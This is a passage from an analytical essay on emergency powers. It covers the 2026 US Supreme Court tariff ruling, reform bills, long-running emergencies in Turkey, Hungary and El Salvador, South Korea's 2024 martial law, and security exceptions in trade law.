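On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The majority reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, and that when Congress delegated tariff powers in other laws, it named them plainly and limited them, which IEEPA does not do. Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear permission from Congress for measures of vast economic or political importance. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, saw no exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes.

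The government's case had some legal support. In 1975 an appeals court had upheld import duties that Nixon imposed under an older emergency law with the same wording. Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito.

After the ruling, the customs service estimated that it would have to refund about $166 billion. The ruling also removed one of the most attractive reasons to declare an economic emergency, since a president can no longer use IEEPA to tax imports at whatever rate he likes.

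But the Court did not decide whether a decades-old trade deficit is an emergency. On 24 March, a month after the ruling, Trump renewed that emergency for another year (message to Congress, reproduced in congress.wiki 2026). Sanctions under IEEPA continued as before. On the day of the ruling, Trump also announced a new import surcharge under a section of the Trade Act of 1974. That section limits surcharges to 150 days unless Congress extends them by law, a kind of limit the National Emergencies Act lacks.

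American courts are therefore willing to decide what an emergency statute allows but reluctant to decide whether there is an emergency. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) points out that judges often treat the second question as a political one. The president's own judgment usually settles it, much as a state's own judgment may be decisive under some treaty security exceptions. Philippine judges must answer the question under the 1987 constitution, although they do so timidly.

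This matters most for the nearly 100 provisions that, by Diamond's count, require only a declaration. On his first day back in office, Trump declared an energy emergency on the grounds that the country produced too little energy. The declaration let him waive limits on his power to direct investment under the Defense Production Act, and the waiver provision contains little that a court could hold him to. Meanwhile, his administration was trying to stop wind farms, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage. Diamond wants judges to look harder at whether the stated reason is the real one.

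Chachko proposes a more modest rule in Notice & Comment. If Congress has passed a specific law on a subject, courts should presume that a broad emergency statute does not let the president bypass that law. This rule would have settled the tariff case without argument about what counts as a major question. It would do less to limit the energy waiver, where the emergency provision is itself the specific law.

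### Bills that would reverse the default

The main reform proposals would end an emergency after 30 days unless both houses of Congress vote to approve it, and would require another vote each year. Other proposals would allow only 20 days. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, by the watchdog group POGO, names two 30-day bills from the 2023–24 Congress, the ARTICLE ONE Act and the REPUBLIC Act. The idea has support in both parties. In 2019, 12 of the 14 members of a Senate committee backed an early version by the Republican senator Mike Lee, according to The Fulcrum. None of these bills has become law, and in November 2026 the law professor Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* was still urging Congress to act.

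The change would have ended the border wall emergency. Trump would have needed majorities in both chambers to continue it, and only 182 representatives and 41 senators sided with him. His veto would not have helped, because the emergency would have expired without a bill for him to veto.

One objection is that Congress might let a necessary emergency declaration lapse through delay or party conflict. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* acknowledges this risk for sunsets on crisis legislation generally, but argues that a failure to renew may reflect real disagreement about whether the crisis continues. Guaranteed floor votes would also make a lapse through delay less likely.

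The workload is a more practical difficulty, because with 54 emergencies in force, each house would have to hold about one renewal vote a week. Members would probably bundle the renewals and stop reading them, and a lapse in sanctions could weaken the country during a negotiation. Lee's bill avoided this by exempting emergencies that relied only on IEEPA, but that exemption would have covered the tariffs. The Cato Institute suggests a compromise that would give IEEPA emergencies 90 days before Congress must approve them and amend the statute to expressly rule out tariffs.

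Approval votes may also achieve little when the president's party controls Congress, as the Philippine extensions showed. On 30 April 2025, 28 days after Trump declared the trade emergency, the Senate split 49 to 49 on a resolution to end it. If the Senate had been voting on whether to approve the emergency, the vice president could have broken the tie in Trump's favour. By October a majority of senators supported ending it, but if approval votes were held yearly, the next one would not have come until the following April.

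The objection that Congress would be interfering with the president's own constitutional powers is weak for powers that come from statutes, because Congress can grant those for 30 days if it can grant them indefinitely. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023) makes a conservative case for limiting declarations, so the argument for reform does not depend on a low opinion of Trump.

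The biggest obstacle is that a president can veto the reform too. Diamond expects Trump to veto the bills, so they would need the same two-thirds majorities that Congress failed to reach in 2019. A bill that took effect only after the next presidential election might have a better chance, because neither party could be sure which party's president it would restrain.

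## Turkey, Hungary and El Salvador: short emergencies renewed for years

The American reform bills would end an emergency unless the legislature voted to continue it. Turkey and El Salvador already had that rule when their emergencies began, and Hungary adopted it in 2022. In all three countries, elected governments followed the renewal rules and still kept emergency powers for years.

| | Turkey | Hungary | El Salvador |
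| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clause in the constitution | Articles 120 and 121 | Article 51 | Articles 29 and 30 |
| Crisis | Coup attempt, July 2016 | Pandemic, 2020; war in Ukraine, 2022 | Gang killings, March 2022 |
| Longest permitted renewal | Four months | 180 days | 30 days |
| Majority needed to renew | Simple | Two-thirds | Three-quarters, for longer detention |
| Renewals | 7 | 7 from November 2022 | 57 |
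| End | July 2018 | May 2026 | Still in force |

### Turkey, 2016 to 2018

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government. Soldiers fired on crowds and pilots bombed parliament. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, whose movement had spent decades placing supporters in the police, the courts and the army. Gülen denied any part in the coup attempt.

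Under the 1982 constitution, the cabinet could declare an emergency over widespread violence aimed at destroying the democratic order. The first term could last up to six months. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government asked for three months, and parliament agreed on 21 July by 346 votes to 115. Parliament later renewed the emergency seven times, for three months each.

During an emergency the cabinet could issue decrees with the force of law. Parliament had 30 days to debate each one, but it didn't debate most of them until early 2018. The constitution also barred challenges to emergency decrees in the Constitutional Court. In 1991 the court had ruled that it could still check whether a decree dealt with the emergency, because one that didn't was not an emergency decree, whatever its title. Police arrested two of the court's judges within days of the 2016 coup attempt, and that October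 the court abandoned its 1991 test and refused to review the new decrees.

The Turkish government used the decrees to dismiss more than 125,000 public employees. Most were named in published lists, without individual reasons or a hearing. The decrees also barred them from public service for life. The government had a serious argument for removing suspected plotters from command of troops before disciplinary boards could meet, but suspending them would have been enough for that. Under European pressure, the government set up a review commission in 2017, which eventually reinstated about 18,000 of some 127,000 applicants.

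Other measures had little to do with the coup. The government replaced elected mayors in more than 90 municipalities run by a Kurdish party, although the Kurdish movement's main party had condemned the coup attempt. One decree abolished elections for university rectors and let the president choose them, and another included a rule on winter tyres for commercial vehicles.

Turkey had also derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own list of rights that no emergency can suspend. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated one of them, the ban on retroactive punishment, by convicting a dismissed teacher largely for using a messaging app.

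The most important decision during the emergency was to amend the constitution. Erdoğan wanted to abolish the post of prime minister and run the government as president. His party and its nationalist allies had enough votes in parliament to call a referendum on the change, but not to amend the constitution outright. By the time of the vote, on 16 April 2017, the leaders of the main Kurdish party were in prison, and governors had used emergency powers to restrict campaign events. A decree in February had also removed the election board's power to punish broadcasters for one-sided coverage. The amendments passed with 51.4 percent of the vote. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe said the two sides had not campaigned on equal terms.

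Nobody can show that the emergency changed the result, but the margin was so small that it may well have. One of the amendments improved the emergency rules by making future emergency decrees lapse if parliament failed to deal with them within three months, but another let the president declare an emergency alone.

Erdoğan took office under the new system on 9 July 2018, and the emergency lapsed ten days later. Within a week parliament passed an ordinary law that kept some of the emergency powers. For three years, ministries could still dismiss employees over alleged terrorist links, and police could hold some suspects for up to 12 days without charge. In 2021 parliament extended both powers for another year.

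### Hungary: from a pandemic to a war

Hungary's constitution calls its most commonly used emergency regime a "state of danger". In 2020 the grounds for declaring one were natural disasters and industrial accidents, and each emergency decree lapsed after 15 days unless parliament prolonged it. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government declared a state of danger over COVID-19 on 11 March. It then asked parliament to prolong all its decrees in advance, including those it had not yet written, until the government decided the emergency was over.

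The bill needed 133 votes and passed on 30 March by 137 to 53. In Gorondi's *Hungary approves extra government powers, with no end date* (2020), a deputy minister defends the missing end date by saying that nobody knew how many months the struggle would take. That uncertainty justifies allowing renewals, but not leaving out an end date. The opposition had offered to grant the powers for a fixed period, with extensions if necessary.

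Some critics exaggerated when they compared the act to Hitler's Enabling Act, since parliament could still withdraw its authorisation, and the government ended the state of danger in June 2020. But the government declared another in November, during the second wave of infections, and Hungary then remained in one for five and a half years.

Hungary's pandemic emergency was still in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Over the next three months the government issued 44 emergency decrees, at least two-thirds of which dealt with the war, according to Horváth's *Government by Decree* (2026). Many were reasonable, such as those helping refugees look for work, but their legal basis was still the pandemic.

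In May 2022 Hungary's parliament added a new ground for declaring an emergency to the constitution, "armed conflict, war situation, or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighboring country". The government declared an emergency on that ground the same day. It also kept 37 pandemic decrees in force by providing that their references to the pandemic also covered the war. Anyone could verify that the war was happening, but the new ground did not require it to endanger Hungary.

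Under new rules that November, a declaration lasted 30 days, after which the government needed a two-thirds vote of parliament to extend it. Each extension could last up to 180 days, and there was no limit on their number. Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally held two-thirds of the seats, and parliament approved seven extensions in a row, each for the full 180 days. In the last vote, in October 2025, members approved an extension to 13 May 2026 by 127 to 56, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025).

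Horváth compared three of the laws authorising the renewals and found their texts nearly identical. The stated justification each time was that the war and its consequences in Hungary "have not changed in the recent period".

### What the Hungarian decrees were for

Between March 2020 and the end of 2024, Horváth counts 1,081 emergency decrees. Of these, 455 departed from existing statutes, and they affected 224 different statutes. The government published its reasons for only ten decrees. At least a hundred had no clear connection to the pandemic or the war, including decrees that:

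- created a special economic zone in Göd, a town near Budapest whose council opposed a large Samsung investment
- restricted teachers' right to strike in February 2022, citing the pandemic
- cut the sales tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27 to 5 percent, citing the war
- let authorities hold public hearings without the public in the room, when residents of some towns were fighting plans for battery factories

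Some of Horváth's figures support the government, because they show that the decrees partly followed the crises. Emergency decrees outnumbered ordinary government decrees during the first wave of the pandemic, but by the last nine months of 2024 they made up less than a fifth of the total. The government overrode the electricity statute more often than any other, and energy prices were a real problem after the invasion.

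The official case for the later renewals is weaker. In October 2025 the deputy prime minister, Zsolt Semjén, said Hungary needed the state of danger to help people fleeing Ukraine. But Telex points out that the government did not count Transcarpathia, the Ukrainian region next to Hungary, as affected by the war. Families from there could not get state housing, and some had ended up homeless.

Courts provided almost no check while Orbán was in power. The European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* records 24 requests in 2025 for Constitutional Court review of emergency measures. The court rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other 15 because the measures were no longer in force. A government can therefore avoid a ruling by repealing a decree once the decree has served its purpose.

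From January 2026, the government needed a further two-thirds authorisation before its decrees could override statutes. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) calls this safeguard "largely illusory", because the same majority would grant the authorisation. On 3 February, about ten weeks before a parliamentary election, the government ordered courts to end their cases on a levy that municipalities had to pay to the state. Budapest, which the opposition governed, was one of the challengers.

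### After the Hungarian election of April 2026

Orbán lost the April election even though it was held under his own emergency. He could have changed the election rules by decree, but Telex quotes a Hungarian Helsinki Committee leader who did not expect anything so drastic. On 6 May the Constitutional Court annulled the parts of the February decree that dealt with court cases. The timing suggests the judges felt freer once the government had lost, though they may just have needed three months to decide.

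The state of danger expired on 13 May, and the new government of Péter Magyar did not renew it. Renewal required a two-thirds majority, which the government probably had, because in July the new parliament adopted a constitutional amendment, which requires the same majority. The expiry rule still helped, because the emergency ended without Magyar having to act.

Much of what Orbán had done by decree outlasted the emergency. In June 2025 his majority had turned a long list of emergency decrees into ordinary law. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), the government argued that a ceasefire in Ukraine was becoming likely, which implied that the emergency might soon end. Yet a month earlier it had extended the emergency for the full 180 days. Another act in 2026 made more of the decrees permanent, and by July the European Commission found that most emergency measures had become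 statutes.

Hungary also has a separate "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which is based on an ordinary statute and has been in force since 2016. Magyar's government came to power promising to restore the rule of law and gave up the other emergency, but in September 2026 it extended this one to the end of the year. The conditions for it no longer exist, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026). The government may need time to write replacement rules, but ten years of renewals have made the migration emergency part of ordinary border policy.

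### El Salvador: 57 renewals

Gangs had controlled many poor neighbourhoods in El Salvador for decades, extorting money from residents and killing those who refused to pay. Between 25 and 27 March 2022 they killed 87 people. On 27 March, at President Nayib Bukele's request, the Legislative Assembly approved a *régimen de excepción* (regime of exception) with 67 of its 84 votes.

The constitution allows this in war, rebellion, epidemic or serious disturbance of public order, among other cases. The emergency suspended detainees' rights to hear why the police had arrested them and to have a lawyer from the start. It also let police hold people for 15 days, rather than 72 hours, before taking them to a judge, which the constitution allows only if three-quarters of the assembly agree.

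A suspension can last up to 30 days. If the circumstances behind it continue, a new decree can prolong it "for an equal period". Critics read this as allowing a single extension, which is a natural reading, but the assembly has treated it as permission to renew without limit. The 57th extension runs from 27 November to 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). By then the emergency will have lasted four years and nine months.

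The assembly now has 60 seats, and Bukele's party, New Ideas, and its allies hold 57. The extensions of August, September and October 2026 each received 57 votes.

The government defends the emergency on grounds of safety. The official murder rate fell from 106.3 per 100,000 people in 2015, among the highest in the world, to 1.9 in 2024. News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026) gives an official count of 1,212 days without a homicide between the start of the emergency and late September 2026, or about three days in four. The count between Bukele's inauguration in June 2019 and the start of the emergency was 114, or about one day in nine.

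These counts leave out some killings, such as those of suspected gang members by police. Most of the fall since 2015 also came before the emergency, and by 2021 the rate was already down to about 18. Journalists and the U.S. government attributed part of that earlier decline to secret deals between officials and the gangs, which Bukele denies. Still, a drop from 18 to about 2 is very large, and people who could not safely cross their own neighbourhoods now can. Bukele won re-election in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote, and his approval in polls has regularly exceeded 80 percent.

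El Salvador had arrested more than 93,000 people under the emergency by September 2026, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026). That is roughly 1.5 percent of the population. Police have arrested people on the basis of tattoos or anonymous calls. Bukele said in 2024 that the authorities had released 8,000 innocent people, and rights groups have recorded more than 400 deaths in custody. The assembly also changed ordinary criminal law to allow mass trials, anonymous judges and longer pretrial detention, and these changes would remain in force if the emergency ended.

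Even a supporter of the original crackdown should find the later renewals hard to justify. The constitution allows renewal only if the circumstances that led to the suspension continue, but the stated purpose in October 2026 was to preserve the results already achieved, as News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026) reports. By that reasoning the emergency need never end, because the government could cite either a rise or a fall in murders as a reason to renew it. The government could reply that the gangs would return if it relaxed the measures. That may be true, but it is an argument for better policing and permanent laws with proper safeguards.

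### Unlimited re-election

El Salvador's constitution long prohibited a president from serving consecutive terms. In May 2021, almost a year before the emergency, the assembly replaced the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In September, the new judges ruled that Bukele could run again.

Amending El Salvador's constitution used to require approval by two assemblies, with an election between them. In January 2025 the assembly changed the rule so that a single assembly could amend the constitution with three-quarters of its votes. On 31 July it both approved and ratified amendments that allowed unlimited presidential re-election and lengthened the term from five years to six, by 57 votes to 3.

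Bukele did not need the emergency clause for any of this. But the emergency made him extremely popular, and the fear of arrest discouraged opposition. In May 2025 police arrested Ruth López, a prominent anti-corruption lawyer at the rights group Cristosal, and in July the group moved its staff out of the country. The authorities charged López with illicit enrichment, an ordinary crime, so the emergency doesn't fully explain her arrest.

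### When one bloc holds the votes

None of the three legislatures refused a renewal. El Salvador had the highest threshold and the shortest terms, yet its emergency has had by far the most renewals. Its high threshold gave no more protection than the simple majority in the Philippines, because the government already had the votes. Even a threshold that rose with each renewal would have made little difference in an assembly where 57 of 60 members vote for every extension.

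A large majority of seats can also come from a much smaller majority of voters. In 2022 Fidesz and its ally won 54 percent of the party-list vote and 68 percent of the seats. In 2024 New Ideas won about 70 percent of the vote and 90 percent of the seats, after the previous assembly had cut the number of seats and changed how they were allocated. A two-thirds rule is supposed to force a government to persuade some of its opponents, but it can't do that when the electoral system gives the government two-thirds of the seats.

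In Turkey, as in the hypothetical parliament of 300, the government had enough votes of its own to renew the emergency but not to amend the constitution. In Hungary and El Salvador the governing bloc had enough to do both. When the Hungarian constitution lacked a suitable ground for an emergency, the bloc added one. A government that can amend the constitution can still gain from emergency powers, because they let it act quickly and without warning its opponents. Hungarian cities, for example, had no chance to argue against the decree that stopped their lawsuits.

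Supporters of all three governments can answer that voters elected these majorities, and that a check which overruled them would be undemocratic. This is a strong argument in El Salvador, where most people clearly want the emergency to continue. But the people who need protection from arrest without a stated reason are a minority. A renewal vote would protect them only if it required the consent of someone whose seat does not depend on the government.

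## South Korea, December 2024: martial law reversed in six hours

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and had to lift it before dawn. His opponents controlled parliament, whereas in Turkey, Hungary and El Salvador the governing bloc had the votes to renew the emergency.

Yoon, a conservative former prosecutor, had narrowly won the presidency in 2022. In April 2024 the opposition, led by Lee Jae Myung's Democratic Party, kept its majority in the National Assembly. The opposition cut his budget and repeatedly voted to impeach his officials, while he vetoed its bills.

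### Article 77

South Korea adopted its present constitution in 1987, as military rule ended. Article 77, as given in Asia Pacific Forum's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, lets the president proclaim martial law "in time of war, armed conflict or similar national emergency" if troops are needed to meet a military necessity or to keep public order. Extraordinary martial law, the stronger of the two forms, allows special measures on warrants, speech, the press, assembly, association, and the powers of the executive and the courts.

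That list leaves out the legislature. The president also cannot dissolve the Assembly, whereas Hindenburg could dissolve the Reichstag. During martial law, the authorities may arrest a member only if they catch him committing a crime.

The cabinet must discuss a declaration of martial law beforehand, and the president must notify the Assembly without delay. If a majority of all Assembly members asks him to lift it, "the President shall comply", in the text UNHCR reproduces. The Assembly has 300 seats, so a majority is 151 votes.

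Article 77 uses the weaker of the two rules considered for the hypothetical 300-member parliament. Martial law has no end date and continues until 151 members vote to lift it, so every member who stays away or cannot get in helps the president.

### The night of 3 December

Yoon met his ministers for about five minutes. Most of them objected, but he announced martial law on live television, accusing the opposition of "anti-state" activity and of siding with North Korea. The times below come from Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law*, The Korea Times (2024) and later investigations.

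| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 10:48 p.m. | Special forces first ask for permission to fly to the Assembly |
| 10:57 p.m. | The Assembly compound closes its entrances |
| 11:25 p.m. | The martial law commander issues his decree |
| 11:31 p.m. | The army command responsible for Seoul approves the flights |
| 11:40 p.m. | Helicopters start landing behind the Assembly |
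| 12:36 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the building |
| 12:48 a.m. | The Assembly opens its session |
| 1:02 a.m. | Members vote 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law |
| About 2 a.m. | The last troops leave the compound |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announces that he is lifting martial law |

The decree banned all political activity, strikes and "fake news", and put the media under military control, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Martial law for a moment* reports. The ban expressly covered the Assembly, although Article 77 gives no power to ban the Assembly's activities.

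Lee live-streamed from his car, calling on citizens and fellow members to go to the Assembly. BBC's *Fear, fury and triumph* says hundreds of people responded. Police were blocking the gates, so Lee, Speaker Woo Won-shik and other members climbed over the fence. Inside, staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. To Vima's *The six hours of chaos that dragged South Korea into martial law* describes members shouting at Woo to hurry because the soldiers were coming, while he urged patience.

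Three hours after the National Assembly voted to lift martial law, Yoon still had not lifted it. The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Approves 'Martial Law Lift Proposal'* reports that the Martial Law Act required him to act through a cabinet meeting. Article 77 of the constitution sets no deadline for complying with the Assembly's vote.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office. On 4 April 2025 all eight sitting judges of the Constitutional Court voted to remove him. The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* sets out their reasons.

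Yoon argued that declaring martial law was a political decision that courts could not review. The judges disagreed and asked whether a crisis had "objectively existed". American judges usually avoid that question, and the Philippine Supreme Court relies on the president's own account of the facts. Yoon cited suspicions of election fraud and the opposition's conduct, including 22 impeachment motions since he took office. The judges replied that only two impeachment cases were pending on 3 December, the disputed bills had not taken effect, and the budget cuts had passed only in committee. Yoon could have dealt with any abuse by vetoing bills or contesting impeachments in court.

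The court also rejected his claim that he had meant martial law only as a warning to the public. Judge Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, translates the court's test as requiring "an actual crisis that cannot be managed by police power alone". The test excludes a crisis that is only expected, much as the Philippine drafters did when they deleted "imminent danger".

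The judges found that Yoon had broken procedure by briefing ministers without letting them deliberate, declaring martial law without the required signatures, and failing to notify the Assembly promptly. They also found that he had tried to stop the Assembly from voting. He had told commanders to "break down the door and pull out those inside", and his defence minister had asked for the locations of the speaker and 14 party leaders for possible arrest.

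The judges did criticise the opposition, saying it should have sought compromise. Won (2025), in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*, values the ruling as a precedent, because Korean courts had previously condemned abuses of emergency power only after the governments responsible had fallen. But the ruling came four months after the declaration, when Yoon was already suspended, and a review that slow cannot stop an overnight seizure of power.

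### Trials and proposals for reform

A district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison on 19 February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He maintains that he used his lawful authority. The appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have asked for the death penalty, according to *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026).

One of Yoon's prison sentences became final in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld seven years for denying ministers their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation afterwards and using presidential guards to resist arrest (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

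Yoon was also convicted of sending drones over Pyongyang in the two months before martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Prosecutors said he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. No armed conflict followed, but if one had, it would have verifiably met Article 77's condition. A verifiable trigger therefore gives little protection when the person who wants the powers can cause the event.

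The Supreme Court has ruled for the defendant in some cases. In November 2026 it overturned, by nine votes to three, former prime minister Han Duck-soo's conviction for aiding martial law. Prosecutors said he had gathered ministers to make the declaration look lawful, but the court found too little proof that he intended this and sent the case back. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* also reports that the Democratic Party, now in government, called the decision a "judicial insurrection" and that some of its leaders threatened to impeach the chief justice. A week later the court confirmed Yoon's acquittal on a charge of lying about the cabinet meeting, according to Yonhap's *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

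Article 77 has not changed. *Ruling party revives push to revise constitution* (Son, 2026) reports that the ruling party set up a task force on constitutional amendment in September 2026. The speaker hopes to finish a revision by 2027, but its main announced purpose is to let future presidents serve two four-year terms. The conservative opposition is against it, according to *Assembly to lead constitutional amendment; Speaker rules out Lee's reelection* (Park, 2026).

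### Why the vote worked

The Assembly's power to end martial law was the only safeguard in Article 77 that had any effect before morning. The others did not stop Yoon, who declared martial law when there was no war or similar emergency, went ahead despite his ministers' objections, and did not notify the Assembly.

The motion to lift martial law received 190 votes, 39 more than the majority it needed but ten short of two-thirds of the Assembly. If South Korea had required two-thirds, as the United States does to override a veto, the vote would not have ended martial law. Impeachment does require two-thirds, and the first attempt, on 7 December, failed because most of Yoon's party boycotted it. The second passed with 204 votes, four more than necessary.

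A low threshold helps only when enough members oppose the president. Opposition members cast 172 of the 190 votes, so they could have ended martial law alone. The other 18 came from a faction of Yoon's People Power Party. The party's leader, Han Dong-hoon, condemned martial law at once, but its floor leader told members to gather at party headquarters instead of the Assembly. If the party had held the majority, the vote would probably have failed, just as the Philippine Congress never revoked Duterte's martial law.

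A constitution cannot guarantee an opposition majority, but it can make one more likely through the timing of elections. South Koreans had elected this Assembly two years into Yoon's term, when he was already unpopular. His party might have done better if they had elected the president and the Assembly on the same day in 2022.

### The soldiers who held back

The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Some troops sent to an election commission building drove slowly or pulled in at rest stops, and others wasted time eating noodles at a convenience store. Many soldiers learned their destination only on the way.

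Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, said three days later that he had kept live ammunition from individual soldiers and told them not to enter the chamber. By then he had good reason to play down his part, though one of his brigade commanders confirmed the ammunition order. But Kwak had known of the plan since 1 December and still sent his troops. The national police chief likewise said he had ignored a request to track politicians, yet he had ordered the complete blockade of the Assembly.

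This reluctance mattered a great deal, because furniture and fire extinguishers would not have stopped special forces determined to get in. Drafters have less control over it than over any other factor, and automated enforcement would remove it altogether. But the wording of the law may have encouraged it. Kwak said that dragging members out was "clearly an illegal act", which was easy to see because nothing in Article 77 lets a president remove legislators. A soldier in Germany in 1933 had no rule as clear to cite when the government arrested opposition politicians, because the president had lawfully suspended personal liberty.

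Memories of military rule probably made the soldiers more cautious too. In May 1980 the army had extended martial law and crushed an uprising in the city of Gwangju, and military rule had lasted until 1987. Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, who helped to organise martial law in December 2024, had dismissed talk of it at his confirmation hearing that September by asking, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?"

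### How close it came to failing

For 43 minutes, the army command responsible for Seoul refused to let the helicopters fly because nobody would explain what the flights were for. Without that delay, and with everything else unchanged, soldiers would have entered the building at about 11:53 p.m., more than an hour before the vote. By the time Yoon ordered commanders to drag members out, between about 12:40 and 12:50 a.m., the session was starting.

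Yoon also made mistakes that a more careful president could avoid. Marcos's soldiers arrested opponents and closed newspapers and broadcasters before he told the public. Yoon announced his plan on television while the Assembly was in session and before his troops were in place. He told the interior minister to cut water and power to news organisations critical of him, but officials did not do so. As many as 70,000 people watched Lee's live stream, and Assembly members learned where to go. If Yoon had deployed his troops and shut down the media before his announcement, the same constitutional text might well have failed to stop him.

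### What drafters can write down

Under South Korea's clause, the Assembly had to vote before soldiers could stop it, and a better text could make such a vote easier to hold. It could bar troops from the parliament building unless the speaker invites them, and let members meet elsewhere or vote remotely if they cannot get in. Remote voting needs safeguards against impersonation and coercion, and a government may cut the network, so it would work best as a backup. The text could also make the vote itself end martial law, so that soldiers and officials would not have to wait for a president to comply.

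A very short initial limit on martial law would help most. If it had lapsed after 48 hours without the Assembly's approval, Yoon would have needed 151 members to come to the chamber and vote for it, rather than just needing to keep enough of them out. A president willing to use force might ignore the deadline, but officers would know exactly when his orders lost their legal basis. The 60 days allowed by the Philippine constitution are far too long, since Marcos's soldiers detained about 100 people in a single night.

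## Security exceptions in trade law: when each state judges its own emergency

South Korea's parliament could overrule Yoon, and its Constitutional Court could remove him. States that sign a treaty have no parliament or police above them. If one of them claims an emergency, the others can object, retaliate or leave. A treaty court can rule on the claim only if the parties have agreed to let it, and it has no soldiers to enforce the ruling.

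Trade law has dealt with this problem for almost eighty years. In the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, governments promise to keep tariffs below agreed ceilings and, with some exceptions, to treat each other's goods alike. The agreement is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law. The WTO has 166 members and appoints panels of experts to hear disputes between them.

### Two ways out of a trade promise

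Article XIX of the GATT lets a government temporarily restore trade barriers when imports cause "serious injury" to a domestic industry. For most of the article's history, the government had to offer the exporting countries compensation, for example by lowering a different tariff. If it did not, they could raise equivalent barriers of their own.

Article XXI deals with security. The WTO's *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel report, reproduces the text, under which a member may take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must fall under one of three headings:

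- nuclear materials
- trade in arms, or in goods that supply a military establishment
- action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations"

Article XXI requires no compensation and sets no time limit. It also lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests.

A self-judging clause lets the party that invokes it decide whether its conditions are met. Whether Article XXI is self-judging depends on what the words "which it considers" cover. If they cover only the need for the action, a panel can still examine whether there is a war or an emergency. If they also cover the three circumstances the article lists, only the member can decide whether one of them exists.

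### Why an escape clause should cost something

The political scientists Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments put clauses like Article XIX into treaties. In their model, two identical countries both do well if both keep tariffs low, but each would do better by raising its own tariffs while the other kept its promise.

1. Each year an unforeseen shock, such as a fall in world prices, changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. Neither government can predict this pressure in later years.
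2. A government that gives in gains an amount B that year. The stronger the pressure, the larger B is.
3. Without an escape clause, a government that raises tariffs ends cooperation for good. It therefore keeps its promise only if B is smaller than the value of future cooperation.
4. With an escape clause, it can pay a cost k, protect its firms for a year and then return to cooperation.
5. It complies when B is below k and invokes the clause when B is higher. But if k is above a limit K, the point at which paying and staying is no better than leaving, a large enough shock makes it leave.

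The value of future cooperation in step 3 is δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N). P is a government's expected yearly payoff when both countries cooperate, N is its payoff when both protect, and δ is the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. If P − N is 2 and δ is 0.8, future cooperation is worth 0.8/0.2 × 2 = 8. In the full model, this value also depends on k, but the example below keeps the value at 8.

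| Gain from protection this year | Clause costs 0 | Clause costs 3 | Clause costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (quiet year) | Invokes | Complies | Complies |
| 5 (bad year) | Invokes | Invokes | Complies |
| 12 (severe shock) | Invokes | Invokes | Leaves the treaty |

If using the clause loses the government 3, it does so only when it needs relief badly enough to accept that loss. If using the clause loses it nothing, the government and its partner both use it every year, which leaves nothing of the agreement. If using the clause loses it 10, the clause has no effect, because the government leaves the agreement after the severe shock and loses only 8.

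An escape clause also makes the treaty easier to conclude. Negotiators will promise lower tariffs if a bad year won't force them to choose between their voters and the whole agreement. They also have less reason to fight over every term, because they are not fixing the division of gains forever.

If a government must compensate its trading partners when it invokes a security exception, nobody has to decide whether the emergency is real, which is the most useful feature of compensation. The partners need to know only whether the government has compensated them, and a government that wants their future cooperation has a reason to do so without being forced. Under a constitution, by contrast, a court or parliament has to judge the president's claim that there is an emergency.

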